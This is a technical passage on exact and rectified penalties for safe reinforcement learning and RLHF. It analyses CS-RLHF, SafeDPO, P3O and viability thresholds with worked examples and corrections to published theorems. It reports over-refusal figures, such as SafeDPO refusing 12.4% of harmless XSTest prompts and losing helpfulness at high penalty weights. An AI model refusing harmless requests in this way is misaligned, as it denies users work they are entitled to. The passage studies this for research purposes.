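A penalty is called exact if it gives the constrained optimum at a finite weight. Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, traces exact penalties to papers by Eremin and Zangwill in the 1960s and treats them as an extension of the "big-M" method in linear programming. He shows that a solution has a finite exact penalty in its neighbourhood if and only if the problem is "calm" there. Roughly, calmness means that loosening the limit by a small amount u improves the best nearby value by at most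 a fixed multiple of u.

Concavity and a margin together guarantee calmness. Without a margin, calmness can fail, as it can with the KL term. Suppose the two-action agent has no allowance, so that only θ = 0 is permitted, and its reference policy takes the unsafe action half the time. The best policy under the penalty is then θ = σ((1 − λ)/β), which is positive for every finite λ. With β = 1 and λ = 10, it is about 0.012%. No finite penalty brings θ to zero, because the slope of the KL divergence goes to −∞ as θ approaches 0. The bound (R + β·K₀)/λ still applies.

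### Why the corner matters

The penalty is exact because it has a sharp corner at the limit. A squared penalty, λ·max(0, θ − 0.1)², is also zero below the limit, but it is almost flat just above it. With this penalty, the best policy in the two-action example is θ = 0.1 + 1/(2λ) for any λ large enough to keep this below 1. That policy is unsafe 12.5% of the time at λ = 20 and 10.05% at λ = 1,000, and it exceeds the limit at any finite λ. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties typically need an infinite weight to be exact, and large weights in deep reinforcement learning can make the gradients noisier and the policy overly cautious.

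Another smooth option gives a small bonus for staying below the limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how a bonus that keeps growing can overshadow the reward, so that a robot stays safe but never reaches its goal. The paper proposes a bonus that levels off at a chosen size α, using a penalty of α·(e^(x/α) − 1) when the excess x is below zero. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In the two-action example with λ = 2 and α = 0.1, the best policy is unsafe about 3% of the time, although the developer allowed 10%.

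### Exact penalties in reinforcement learning

Zhang, Shen and colleagues believed that their paper, *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), was the first to apply exact penalties to constrained policy optimisation. Their algorithm, P3O, adds a rectified penalty to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that keeps each update to the policy small. Their theorem states that, for a single update, the penalised and constrained problems have the same optimal solutions if the penalty weight is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier.

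The condition that the penalty weight be "at least as large" as the threshold λ* should be "larger than". In the two-action example, λ* is 1, and at λ = 1 the policy that is always unsafe ties with the one the developer wants. The last step of the proof derives a contradiction from a chain of inequalities, but this works only if at least one of them is strict. In a theorem he credits to Clarke, Burke correctly requires the weight to be strictly above the threshold to guarantee that every optimum satisfies the constraint.

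A harder problem is that the proof assumes the constrained optimum also maximises the Lagrangian. This holds when the agent can choose any mixture of policies, but a network of fixed size may be unable to represent the mixture. Averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their behaviour, so V may not be concave when restricted to policies that one network can represent.

In an extreme case, the network can produce only two policies. The cautious one earns 0 at a cost of 0, and the bold one earns 0.9 at a cost of 0.15. The limit is 0.1, so the cautious policy has a margin of 0.1, and with R = 1 the formula R/ξ gives a threshold of 10. But at λ = 12 the bold policy scores 0.9 − 12 × 0.05 = 0.3, and it scores higher than the cautious policy until λ reaches 18. If the agent could mix the two, using the bold policy two-thirds of the time, it would meet the limit exactly and earn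 0.6, more than either policy scores at λ = 12. A finite exact penalty still exists here, but R/ξ no longer gives its size. The simple bound R/λ remains valid because it doesn't depend on concavity. At λ = 12 it allows an excess of 0.083, and the bold policy's excess is 0.05.

Real networks can produce far more than two policies. Paternain and colleagues' approximation result suggests that a flexible enough network comes close to the concave case, but how close a particular language model comes is unknown.

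Training also has to estimate the expected cost from samples. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) points out that the gradient of such a penalty normally requires separate estimates of the constraint's value and slope, which introduces bias. This bias can be large. Suppose the two-action agent computes its excess from batches of 20 actions. Even at θ = 0.1, about a third of batches contain three or more unsafe actions and incur a penalty, while batches with fewer than two receive no bonus to offset it. If training maximises the average of these batch scores, the best θ is about 8.7% at λ = 2 and about 1.9% at λ = 20. The size of λ therefore matters again, and a large value makes the agent much safer than the limit requires.

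Zhang and colleagues found a related drawback of large penalty weights in P3O, which estimates the effect of an update using states that the previous policy visited. The worst-case error of this estimate grows in proportion to the weight. They therefore either raise the weight gradually up to a cap or rescale the reward and cost estimates so that one fixed weight suits different tasks.

In experiments, P3O ended close to the cost limit. One task, with a limit of 50, rewards a simulated ant for moving in a wide circle but requires it to stay inside a smaller region. Over five training runs, P3O averaged a cost of 46.2 and a reward of 254. PPO with an adaptive multiplier stayed further below the limit, with a cost of 27.7 and a reward of 190, while constrained policy optimisation, an older method, exceeded it with a cost of 57.7. On a second task, with a limit of 0.5, P3O averaged a cost of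 0.51 ± 0.10. This is roughly what one would expect from a method that aims exactly at the limit, and it leaves no safety margin for estimation errors.

A developer can also set a limit for each state. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) penalizes only the expected future cost above the limit at each state and then averages the penalties, so a safe state can't offset a dangerous one. The penalty weight λ must then be at least as large as the largest multiplier at any state. For a language model, the equivalent would be to limit the average cost for each prompt separately. Safe answers about gardening could no longer offset dangerous answers to other prompts, but λ would have to be large enough for the prompt where safety requires giving up the most reward.

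### Certifiable Safe RLHF

Pandit and colleagues apply the rectified penalty to language models in a paper from 2025 that they revised in 2026. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

E[r] − λ·max(0, E[c] − d)

with a fixed λ, in place of Safe RLHF's adaptive multiplier. In practice they add a KL term and a term that keeps the model good at imitating its original example answers. During training they average the cost over each small batch. If the average is above d, the update includes the gradient of the cost with weight λ, and if not, the update ignores cost.

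Their main theorem assumes |r| ≤ R_max. If π* solves the original constrained problem and π̂ maximises the penalised objective, then π̂ earns at least as much reward as π*. The expected cost of π̂ is at most d + ε if λ ≥ R_max/ε.

The first part holds because π* incurs no penalty, so the penalised score of π̂ is at least the reward of π*. Removing the penalty cannot lower the score of π̂, so its reward is also at least that of π*. However, π̂ may get any extra reward by going over the limit.

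The second part repeats the simple bound as a proof by contradiction. If π̂ exceeded the limit by more than ε, its penalised score would be less than R_max − λε, which is at most 0. The proof then relies on the claim that π* scores at least 0, which would make π* better than π̂. But the theorem assumes only that |r| ≤ R_max, so π* might have a negative reward.

The stated constant fails when rewards can be negative. Let the safe action earn −1 at no cost and the unsafe action earn +1 at a cost of 1, with a limit of 0. Here R_max is 1, so for ε = 2/3 the theorem requires λ = 1.5. An agent that is always unsafe scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which beats the −1 of an agent that is always safe. It exceeds the limit by 1, more than the theorem's bound of 2/3. Adding R_max to every reward puts the rewards between 0 and 2R_max without changing any comparison between policies, so the condition should be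 λ ≥ 2R_max/ε. This matters in practice because reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero and often give negative scores.

The size of R_max matters more than the factor of 2. CS-RLHF's cost scores lie between 0 and 1, and its listed settings include λ = 20 and a clipping range of 50 for scores. If rewards can reach ±50, the corrected theorem allows the expected cost to exceed the limit by 5, which rules nothing out because costs can't exceed 1. With rewards between −5 and 5, it allows an excess of 0.5. Guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.05 with rewards of up to ±50 would require a λ of 2,000. If refusals leave a margin below the cost limit, the exact-penalty result can give a better guarantee, but Pandit and colleagues don't use a margin in their theorem.

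The listed limits, −0.4 and −0.5, are also odd. Scores between 0 and 1 can't average below zero, so if the limits are taken literally, no policy is feasible, the theorem doesn't apply, and the penalty is always active, which makes it a linear penalty with a fixed weight. The values may instead follow the sign convention of Safe RLHF, in which −0.4 means a limit of 0.4 on the mean. The constraint would then be feasible but weak. By Markov's inequality, a mean cost of 0.4 allows up to 80% of responses to score 0.5 or more, the level at which the cost model flags them.

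Pandit and colleagues describe harmlessness under their objective as non-negotiable because violations always incur a penalty, but in training this is true only when the average score of a batch exceeds the limit. A batch with three responses that score 0.1 and one that scores 0.9 has a mean of 0.3, so under a limit of 0.4 the dangerous response incurs no penalty. Penalising each response separately would prevent this. They do so when choosing among several finished responses, but not in training.

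### What the CS-RLHF experiments show about the penalty

Pandit and colleagues trained one version with λ varying between 3 and 10 and another with λ fixed at 30. With the varying λ, nearly half of the previously unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) fell below the cost model's cut-off of 0.5. With λ = 30, every response in the comparison did, but helpfulness suffered. Many responses received low reward scores, including ones that were safe and potentially useful.

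They attribute the weaker result partly to the instability of a changing multiplier. The comparison can't establish that, because the fixed multiplier was also at least three times as large as any value in the changing multiplier's range. A run with λ fixed at 6, for example, would have separated the effect of changing the multiplier from the effect of its size.

The loss of helpfulness is harder to reconcile with the theory. Above the exact-penalty threshold, the best policy is the same for every λ, so a larger penalty should not reduce reward. Something outside the theorem must have caused the loss. Noise in the batch averages would be enough, as in the example with batches of 20. So would a limit that no policy can meet, since the penalty would then always be active and a larger λ would always reduce reward further. Training may also have stopped short of the optimum.

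In the main evaluation, human judges compared responses from CS-RLHF and Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, some of them jailbreaks. On harmlessness, CS-RLHF won 677 comparisons, lost 455 and tied 40, a win rate of 59% with ties counted as half. On helpfulness, it won 602, lost 503 and tied 67, a win rate of 54%. Its win rates against SACPO, a method that aligns a model in successive steps, were 60% on helpfulness and 52% on harmlessness. The harmlessness result against SACPO was 554 wins to 509 losses, and two equally good models would produce a gap that large about one time in six.

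These win rates don't measure the effect of the penalty alone, because CS-RLHF changed both the cost model and the penalty. Pandit and colleagues also trained all four combinations of cost model and penalty, and had people judge the responses to prompts from their own test set and from JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 jailbreak prompts.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench |
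|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Linear, adaptive λ | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Rectified, fixed λ | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Linear, adaptive λ | 75.3% | 71.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Rectified, fixed λ | 93.6% | 91.5% |

With the old cost model, the new penalty raised the share of safe responses by 6 percentage points on the paper's own prompts and 10.5 on JailbreakBench. With the new cost model, the gains were 18 and 20.5 points. One reason for the larger gains may be that the new cost model agrees better with human judgements, which a later section examines. Another may be scale, since a fixed λ has a different effect on scores between 0 and 1 than on unbounded scores.

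Even this comparison changes both the rectification and the weight, which is fixed in the rectified penalty and adaptive in the linear one. The new cost model's scores can't be negative, so if the limit really was below zero, the penalty was always active in the runs with that model, and the improvement there came from the fixed weight alone. The old cost model does give negative scores, so in those runs a policy could meet such a limit and the rectification could take effect.

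## Penalising unsafe outputs when the model samples its answers

The unsafe-output penalty M applies to each response separately, so safe responses in the same batch can't offset a dangerous one, as they can in CS-RLHF. Let f(x, y) be 1 for a flagged response and 0 for any other. With KL regularisation, training maximises

E[r(x, y) − M·f(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

If we treat the whole response as a single choice, we can calculate how often the best policy gives a flagged response, and therefore how large M needs to be. The required M is far smaller than the bounds in the previous section suggest.

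### The odds of a flagged response

The objective is ordinary RLHF with r − M·f as the reward, so its best policy has the familiar form:

π_M(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)·exp((r(x, y) − M·f(x, y))/β) / Z(x).

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any bounded reward and cost, which includes the flag because it is a cost that takes the values 0 and 1.

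Now fix one prompt, and let q be the probability that the reference policy gives a flagged response to it. Adding up π_M over the flagged responses and dividing by the total for the unflagged ones makes Z(x) cancel:

odds of a flagged response = (q/(1 − q))·(A₁/A₀)·e^(−M/β).

Here A₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference policy's flagged responses, and A₀ is the same average over its unflagged ones. If rewards lie between 0 and R, then A₁ is at most e^(R/β) and A₀ is at least 1, so the odds are at most (q/(1 − q))·e^((R − M)/β). A probability of at most δ means odds of at most δ/(1 − δ). Solving for M gives the penalty that is always enough:

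M ≥ R + β·log[(q/(1 − q))·((1 − δ)/δ)],

where log is the natural logarithm. The R cancels the largest reward advantage that a flagged response could have over an unflagged one. The second term moves the odds from where the reference policy puts them to where the developer wants them.

With R = 1, β = 0.1 and a tolerance of one flagged response in a thousand, M needs to be about 1.55 if the reference policy gives flagged responses to a prompt 20% of the time. With no penalty, the best policy for the same prompt could give a flagged response 99.98% of the time, because at β = 0.1 a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000.

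The simple bound from the previous section, (R + β·K₀)/λ, also applies here, because when the cost is the flag and the limit is zero, the rectified penalty λ·max(0, E[f]) is the same as subtracting λ from the reward for each flagged response. To guarantee that at most one response in a thousand is flagged, this bound needs a penalty of about 1,022. That is much larger than 1.55 because the bound makes no assumption about which policies a network can represent, whereas 1.55 requires a policy that can set the probability of every response separately.

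A penalty of 1.55 is exactly what is needed in the worst case, where every flagged response earns R and every unflagged one earns nothing, as in the two-action example. If the two groups earn similar rewards, A₁ and A₀ are about equal, so R drops out and a penalty of 0.55 would be enough. A developer shouldn't count on this, since a full answer to a dangerous question is usually more helpful than a refusal.

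The bound follows algebraically from the standard formula and applies only to the exact optimum of the objective, which a trained network may not reach. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves the same threshold as a lemma. The lemma assumes that the reference policy gives a safe response to every prompt with at least some fixed probability, which bounds q from above and makes one value of M sufficient for all prompts.

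### One penalty for many prompts

At the optimum, the odds of a flagged response fall exponentially as M rises. Raising M by β·log 10, which is 0.23 when β = 0.1, divides the odds by ten. On the prompt with q = 20%, reducing the probability of a flagged response from one in a thousand to one in a million requires raising M from 1.55 to 2.24. No finite M brings the probability to zero, because e^(−M/β) is always positive.

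The required penalty also depends on the prompt. The table keeps R = 1 and β = 0.1. Its last column shows the bound if the developer sets M for the prompt with q = 20% and uses that M for every prompt.

| Flagged share under the reference policy, q | M needed for one in 1,000 | Bound if M stays at 1.552 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.77 | 0.00004% |
| 20% | 1.55 | 0.1% |
| 99% | 2.15 | 28% |
| 99.9999% | 3.07 | 99.98% |

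The third prompt starts with odds of 99 to 1, which is 396 times the odds on the second. The penalty shrinks both odds by the same factor, so the bound on the third prompt's odds is also 396 times the bound on the second's. As a probability, the third prompt's bound is 28%.

Averaging over prompts can hide this, as it can with a chance constraint. If 1% of prompts resemble the third and the rest resemble the second, the overall bound is about 0.4%.

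M grows only with the logarithm of the odds. In the last row, the reference policy gives an acceptable response once in a million attempts, and a penalty of 3.07 still suffices. So a developer who can't measure q for each prompt can choose M for a very pessimistic q and use that M for every prompt.

The penalty has no effect at q = 1, where the reference policy gives only flagged responses. M then lowers the reward of every response the policy could give by the same amount, which cancels in Z(x), so the best policy is the same for every M. The policy also can't switch to a refusal that the reference policy never gives, because the KL divergence would be infinite. In a language model, the softmax keeps q below 1. But reinforcement learning improves a policy using the responses it samples, and a refusal with a probability of 10^(−12) is too rare to turn up. The formula gives a modest M of 4.45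 for such a prompt, but training would almost certainly never find the policy that the formula describes.

M also has to change with β. For q = 20%, the required penalty rises from 1.06 at β = 0.01 to 6.52 at β = 1, because a larger β preserves more of the reference policy's tendency to give unsafe answers. A developer who strengthens the KL term to keep training stable without raising M may therefore make the optimal policy less safe.

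M multiplies the probability of every flagged response by the same factor and does not change the ratios among unflagged responses. Given that the optimal policy produces an unflagged response, the probability of each one is therefore the same whether M is 2 or 2,000. Raising M past the threshold does not make unflagged answers less helpful, but it also does not make harmful responses less likely if the cost model fails to flag them.

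### Entropy regularisation over many steps

The formula gives probabilities for complete responses, but a language model writes one token at a time. To follow π_M exactly, the model would need the right probability for each next token, which requires a sum over every way the text could continue. Chittepu and colleagues point out that nobody can compute this sum, so methods that steer a frozen model token by token can only approximate the policy in the formula. They treat the result as exact only for methods that score whole responses.

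In control problems, the steps also matter because each action changes which actions are safe later. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove a counterpart of the bound for this setting in *Viability of Future Actions*. Their agent maximises discounted reward plus a temperature α times the entropy of its policy at each step, minus a penalty p on failure. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. Adding an entropy bonus is the same as applying KL regularisation with a reference policy that picks every action equally often, so α corresponds to β.

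The result concerns critical actions, which take the agent from a viable state to one where failure has occurred or is inevitable. A state is viable if the agent can still avoid failure forever. A policy is δ-safe if, in every viable state, it takes each critical action with probability at most δ. The theorem is that for any δ and any positive temperature, every penalty above some finite threshold makes the optimal policy δ-safe. As the penalty grows, the optimal policy's probabilities for the remaining actions also approach those of the best policy that never takes a critical action.

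The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, a discount factor below 1, and deterministic dynamics, so that an action always has the same result. The penalty signal must be zero for as long as the agent keeps itself viable and must turn positive at some point if it doesn't. Under these conditions the proof gives an explicit threshold for δ-safety:

p > [U − V + α·(S + log(1/δ))]/k.

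U is an upper bound on the reward available after a critical action, V is a lower bound on the value of a safe one, and S bounds the entropy the agent can still collect. The constant k is the smallest discounted damage that can follow a critical action. If failure comes late, k is very small and the penalty p has to be very large. This is also the main problem for policies without regularisation.

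This formula has the same structure as the single-choice one, with a reward gap plus the temperature times the logarithm of 1/δ, but it is a poor way to choose p. In the simplest of the paper's experiments, with four actions and a discount factor of 0.95, S is 111, although no policy can collect more than 28 in discounted entropy. The part that depends on δ is only 6.9 when δ is one in a thousand.

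A δ-safe policy can also fail often, because δ only bounds the probability of one action at one step. If δ is 0.001 and the agent faces one critical action at each of 1,000 steps, the probability that it takes at least one of them can be as high as 63%. Reducing this to 1% requires a δ of about 10^(−5). By the formula, this adds 4.6·α/k to the penalty, which is manageable unless k is very small.

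Once the penalty exceeds some finite threshold, every critical action is less likely than the most likely safe action in the same state, so an agent that always takes its most probable action never takes a critical one. Massiani and colleagues call this the mode of the policy, and engineers often deploy it on robots. The idea carries over poorly to chatbots, because choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't generally produce the most probable response, and many developers sample on purpose to get varied answers.

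### Experiments with penalties and temperature

The first experiment uses a small grid with a cliff in the middle of the bottom row. The agent loses one unit of reward per step until it reaches the right-hand column. Massiani and colleagues computed the optimal policies directly, without training a network. The policies became safer as the penalty p rose and less safe as the temperature α rose. For any fixed penalty, a high enough temperature made the policy unsafe, as the formula predicts.

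A higher temperature also had a benefit when the penalty was large enough, because it kept policies further from the cliff. Fewer actions are safe near the edge, so an agent trained to keep its choices spread out avoids going there. The extra distance should help if something disturbs the agent's movements, and the next two experiments tested this with simulated robots. The researchers trained the policies without disturbances, then deployed the mode of each policy, added random noise to its actions, and counted the episodes without a failure. They used 25 training runs per temperature and 100 episodes per run.

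In one task, a pendulum gets more reward the closer it leans to 40°, which is too far for its motor to hold. Falling to 90° incurs a penalty of 90. With noise of up to ±1 on a motor command that ranges from −2 to 2, policies trained at temperature 0.1 avoided failure in 16% of episodes. Policies trained at temperature 0.5 avoided failure in every episode by leaning less, which reduced their reward. A one-legged hopping robot showed the same trend, with more variation between runs. At a noise level of 0.5, its success rate rose from 31% at temperature 0.1 to 92% at temperature 0.8. At the highest temperatures, some robots learned to stand still.

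These robot experiments are evidence that the mode resists noise, a claim the paper doesn't prove. They don't test the δ-safety theorem, because the researchers didn't measure in them how often the sampled policy took a critical action. The researchers measured this only in the cliff experiment, where the policy was an exact optimum.

### SafeDPO and the infinite penalty

As M goes to infinity, the single-choice policy converges to the reference policy restricted to unflagged responses and reweighted by e^(r/β). This policy solves the almost-sure version of the problem, which Safe RLHF relaxed to an average. SafeDPO, a method from LG AI Research, targets the almost-sure version directly by giving every unsafe response a reward of minus infinity. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025) describe this in the first version of their paper as a penalty method with an infinite coefficient. The method relies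 on a similar assumption about safe responses, and they suggest that a refusal such as "I cannot answer that" will meet it.

Nobody can put minus infinity into a training run, but DPO learns from comparisons and doesn't need the number. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a reward of minus infinity loses to any safe response with certainty. So SafeDPO starts from pairs in which people picked the more helpful response and labelled each one safe or unsafe, and then edits the data:

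- If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

Ordinary DPO then trains the model on the edited pairs, without a reward model, a cost model or sampling during training. The 2025 version kept pairs in which both responses were unsafe and trained the model to prefer the more helpful one. The infinite penalty does not justify this preference, because the difference between two rewards of minus infinity is undefined. The 2026 version removes these pairs.

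SafeDPO adds one setting to DPO, a margin Δ. For each pair, DPO computes a gap u, which is β times the difference in how much training has raised the log-probabilities of the two responses, and it minimises −log σ(u). In an edited pair with one safe and one unsafe response, the safe response is always the preferred one, so the loss keeps falling as u grows and has no minimum at any finite u. SafeDPO replaces u with u − Δ on these pairs, which keeps the updates larger for longer. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin doesn't change the optimum, since the ideal gap is infinite with or without it. Real training stops at a finite gap, however, and in practice a margin of 50 hurt helpfulness. With a margin that large, training keeps lowering the probability of the unsafe response at full strength even when it is already unlikely.

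In *BSO*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) connect the margin to a finite penalty. If the pairs keep their original order and the margin equals M, the policy that minimises the loss is exactly π_M. A large M makes this version numerically unstable because the loss contains factors of e^M and e^(−M), which explode or vanish. The researchers therefore also swap and drop pairs, then use a moderate margin. After the swap, the margin no longer acts as the penalty in the formula, so a developer can't substitute Δ for M to calculate a failure rate.

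### How well SafeDPO works

Kim and colleagues used SafeDPO to train a version of Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 pairs from the Safe RLHF project, with β = 0.1 and Δ = 10. On the test prompts, the project's unified cost model scored about 97% of the trained model's responses as safe, and GPT-4 judged all of them safe. In a smaller test with 100 prompts and two responses to each, human annotators labelled 94.3% safe. The cost model may have misclassified some of the 3% it flagged, but the human result suggests that the trained model falls short of the theoretical optimum, which never gives an unsafe response.

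The swap seems to matter most. DPO trained only for helpfulness gave safe responses 38.6% of the time by the cost model's scores. Removing the pairs in which the preferred response was unsafe raised this to 50.5%, and adding a margin of 10 as well raised it only to 62.1%. SafeDPO did well even with no margin. It keeps many of the pairs that filtering removes and reverses them, so the model learns from cases where an unsafe answer was more helpful than a safe one. These cases are why the formula for M includes R.

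In the human test, Safe RLHF was about as safe as SafeDPO, at 93.2%, a difference of about two responses out of 200. The researchers told annotators to ignore safety when judging helpfulness. The annotators rated about half of each method's responses helpful, compared with 87% for the model before safety training. SafeDPO's advantage in this comparison is that it is simpler.

The methods differed more clearly on XSTest, a benchmark of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones. Some of the harmless prompts look dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in the video game Call of Duty. GPT-5.1 judged the responses.

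| Method | Safe responses to unsafe prompts | Full or partial refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO for helpfulness | 14.5% | 0% |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SACPO | 86% | 2.4% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the hard constraint, which they say makes the model cautious in borderline cases. But at the exact optimum, even an infinite penalty leaves the choice among safe responses unchanged, so a harmless prompt with helpful, safe answers should get them as often as before. The refusals more likely come from the network, which has to learn where the boundary lies from a limited set of examples. Lowering the probability of answers about killing people also lowers the probability of answers about killing people in video games. CS-RLHF's loss of helpfulness at λ = 30 was a similar case.

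An independent comparison was less favourable to SafeDPO. Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with SafeDPO and with Safe RLHF, and tested both on 1,024 prompts. Safe RLHF balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best of all the methods they tried, whether the judge was GPT-4o-mini or the unified reward and cost models that Kim and colleagues had used. They also sampled several responses from a model without safety training and kept the one with the highest r − 0.6·c. By the unified models' scores, the responses chosen this way were more helpful than SafeDPO's and about as harmless.

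They also found a reason to be careful about using language models as judges. Across all methods, GPT's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the unified models' scores, so GPT seems to have scored something closer to overall quality. Kim and colleagues suspected the same of their own results, in which GPT-4 rated SafeDPO the most helpful method.

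## How large a penalty must be when failure can come many steps later

A failure can become unavoidable long before it happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car going too fast to stop for a pedestrian. The penalty for hitting the pedestrian therefore has to discourage the earlier decision to speed up.

With a discount factor of γ, a penalty k steps away counts for only γ^k of its size, so the penalty must be larger when failure can come later. At γ = 0.9, a penalty 10 steps away counts for 35% of its size, and one 50 steps away for 0.5%. The penalty must also outweigh any reward the agent collects on the way to the failure.

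### States from which the agent can still avoid failure

*Safe Value Functions*, by Massiani and colleagues, starts from a failure set, the states the system must never enter, such as a robot lying on the ground. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the agent can still avoid failure. Outside it, the system will fail whatever the agent does, so a car going too fast to avoid a collision has already left the kernel before it crashes. A policy is safe if it keeps the system in the kernel whenever the system starts there.

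The time to failure, T_f, is the largest number of steps that can pass between leaving the kernel and failing. The main theorem assumes that T_f is finite, which always holds in a deterministic system with finitely many states. An agent that survived for more steps than there are states would revisit a state. It could then repeat the same loop forever without failing, so it would have been inside the kernel all along.

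### The threshold theorem

The agent maximises discounted reward and pays a penalty p once, when it enters the failure set. After that, it receives nothing. Massiani and colleagues prove that there is a finite threshold p* above which every optimal policy is safe and also earns as much as any safe policy can. In discrete time, the threshold is

p* = [R_U·(1 − γ^(T_f + 1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min] / γ^(T_f).

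R_U is the highest reward available outside the viability kernel. R_out is the highest reward for a step that ends outside the kernel, and R_in is the lowest reward for a step that ends inside it. V_min is the lowest value that the best safe policy has from any viable state.

The proof looks at the last viable state that an unsafe policy visits, and compares leaving the kernel with staying in it.

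1. Once outside, the agent collects at most R_U on each of T_f + 1 steps, and the penalty is at most T_f steps away. Its value is therefore at most B = R_U·(1 − γ^(T_f + 1))/(1 − γ) − γ^(T_f)·p.
2. Leaving is worth at most R_out + γB. Staying, and then following the best safe policy, is worth at least R_in + γV_min.
3. If p is above p*, staying is worth more, so no policy that leaves the kernel can be optimal.
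4. Safe policies never pay the penalty, so their penalised score is simply their reward. The best of them solves the constrained problem, and it stays the same for every p above the threshold.

This result is stronger than the one for sampled answers, where the KL term kept the probability of a flagged response above zero at any finite penalty. However, it applies only when the constraint allows no risk. If some risk is allowed, a linear penalty can fail, as in the two-action example.

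Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best safe policy from some viable state earns nothing. With γ = 0.9 and T_f = 10, an agent that leaves the kernel can collect a reward of 1 on each of 12 steps, for a discounted value of 7.18 when it decides to leave. The penalty comes 11 steps after that decision and is discounted to 31% of its size, so it must exceed 7.18/0.314, or about 23. With T_f = 50, the rewards are worth 9.96, but the penalty is discounted to 0.46% of its size, so the threshold is about 2,150.

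| Time to failure, T_f | Threshold at γ = 0.9 | Threshold at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 23 | 13 |
| 50 | 2,150 | 68 |
| 100 | 418,000 | 177 |

When failure comes many steps after the action that causes it, raising the discount factor γ can prevent it far more effectively than raising the penalty. But developers can't always choose γ freely, because it also changes which safe policy is best.

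### How the discount factor and the rewards change the threshold

A larger discount factor can also raise the threshold. In one of Massiani and colleagues' examples, a robot on a shelf loses 1 unit of reward per second until it reaches the far end, which is 5 seconds from the ledge. If it drives off the ledge, it gains 1 per second while it falls, and then it breaks. Time is continuous, and a reward t seconds away is weighted by e^(−t/τ), so a larger τ means a more far-sighted agent. With a fall of one second, the threshold is 59 at τ = 0.2, 4.3 at τ = 2 and 5.4 at τ = 10. It is high at τ = 0.2 because the agent barely takes the impact into account, and it is higher at τ = 10 than at τ = 2 because a more far-sighted agent gives more weight to the reward lost while crossing the shelf.

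The length of the fall matters more. At τ = 1, lengthening the fall from one second to five raises the threshold from 4.4 to 295. Massiani and colleagues conclude that if one doomed state leads to another, developers should penalise the earlier one. In this example, that means penalising the robot when it goes over the ledge instead of when it hits the floor.

This requires the developer to recognise doomed states, which is often the hard part. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) avoids this requirement by making the penalty grow during the episode. The penalty for a failure at step t is 1/(γ^t·(1 − γ)), so the growth cancels the discounting. However long the delay, the penalty discounted to any earlier step is at least 1/(1 − γ), the value of a reward of 1 on every step forever. The drawback is that the penalty can become very large, reaching about 14 billion for a failure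 after 200 steps at γ = 0.9.

The reward function affects the threshold too. Massiani and colleagues also simulated a satellite that fails if it comes too close to a planet or drifts out of radio range. The task is to reach a stable orbit at a distance of 10. They computed the optimal policies on a grid of 401 × 301 states with γ = 0.6, so a penalty eight steps away is discounted to less than 2% of its size.

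When the satellite was rewarded only for reaching the stable orbit, any positive penalty was enough. A reward of 1 for being within 1 unit of the right distance, at any speed, raised the required penalty to 111. The satellite can collect this reward while moving too fast to avoid failing later. A different reward function, which subtracted reward for moving fast and for using the thruster, needed a penalty of 136. Both are examples of reward shaping, in which developers add extra rewards to make a task easier to learn, and both needed a penalty more than a hundred times the size of a typical reward.

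The formula for p* can also be wrong when every reward outside the kernel is negative, because the bound in step 1 assumes that an agent there gains by surviving longer. Suppose an agent loses 1 on every step until it reaches a goal seven steps away, and γ = 0.9. It could also fail on the next step, but other ways of failing take up to 10 steps, so T_f = 10. The formula gives p* = −4.7, which implies that any positive penalty is enough. With a penalty of 1, however, the agent loses 2.8 in total by failing immediately and 5.2 by walking to the goal, so it prefers to fail. The theorem's main claim still holds, because some finite penalty works. Setting R_U to zero whenever it is negative repairs the formula, which then gives a threshold of 15 in this example, where the true threshold is 3.7.

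### A charge on every step after failure

Thomas and colleagues use a penalty that continues forever. Once the agent enters an unsafe state, it stays there and receives a reward of −w on every step. These penalties total w/(1 − γ) when discounted to the moment of failure.

They call a state irrecoverable if it isn't unsafe yet but leads to an unsafe state whatever the agent does. Their main assumption is that this takes at most H* steps, so H* plays the role of T_f. For a car, H* depends on how long it takes to brake to a standstill. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, their lemma states that every safe action is better than every unsafe one in the same state when

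w > (r_max − r_min)/γ^(H*) − r_max.

An agent that takes an unsafe action earns at most r_max per step until it fails, and −w per step afterward. If it takes a safe action instead, it can earn at least r_min per step forever. Comparing these returns gives the threshold for w, which depends only on the reward range, the discount factor and the longest delay before failure. A developer can therefore calculate it without knowing V_min or where the viability kernel ends.

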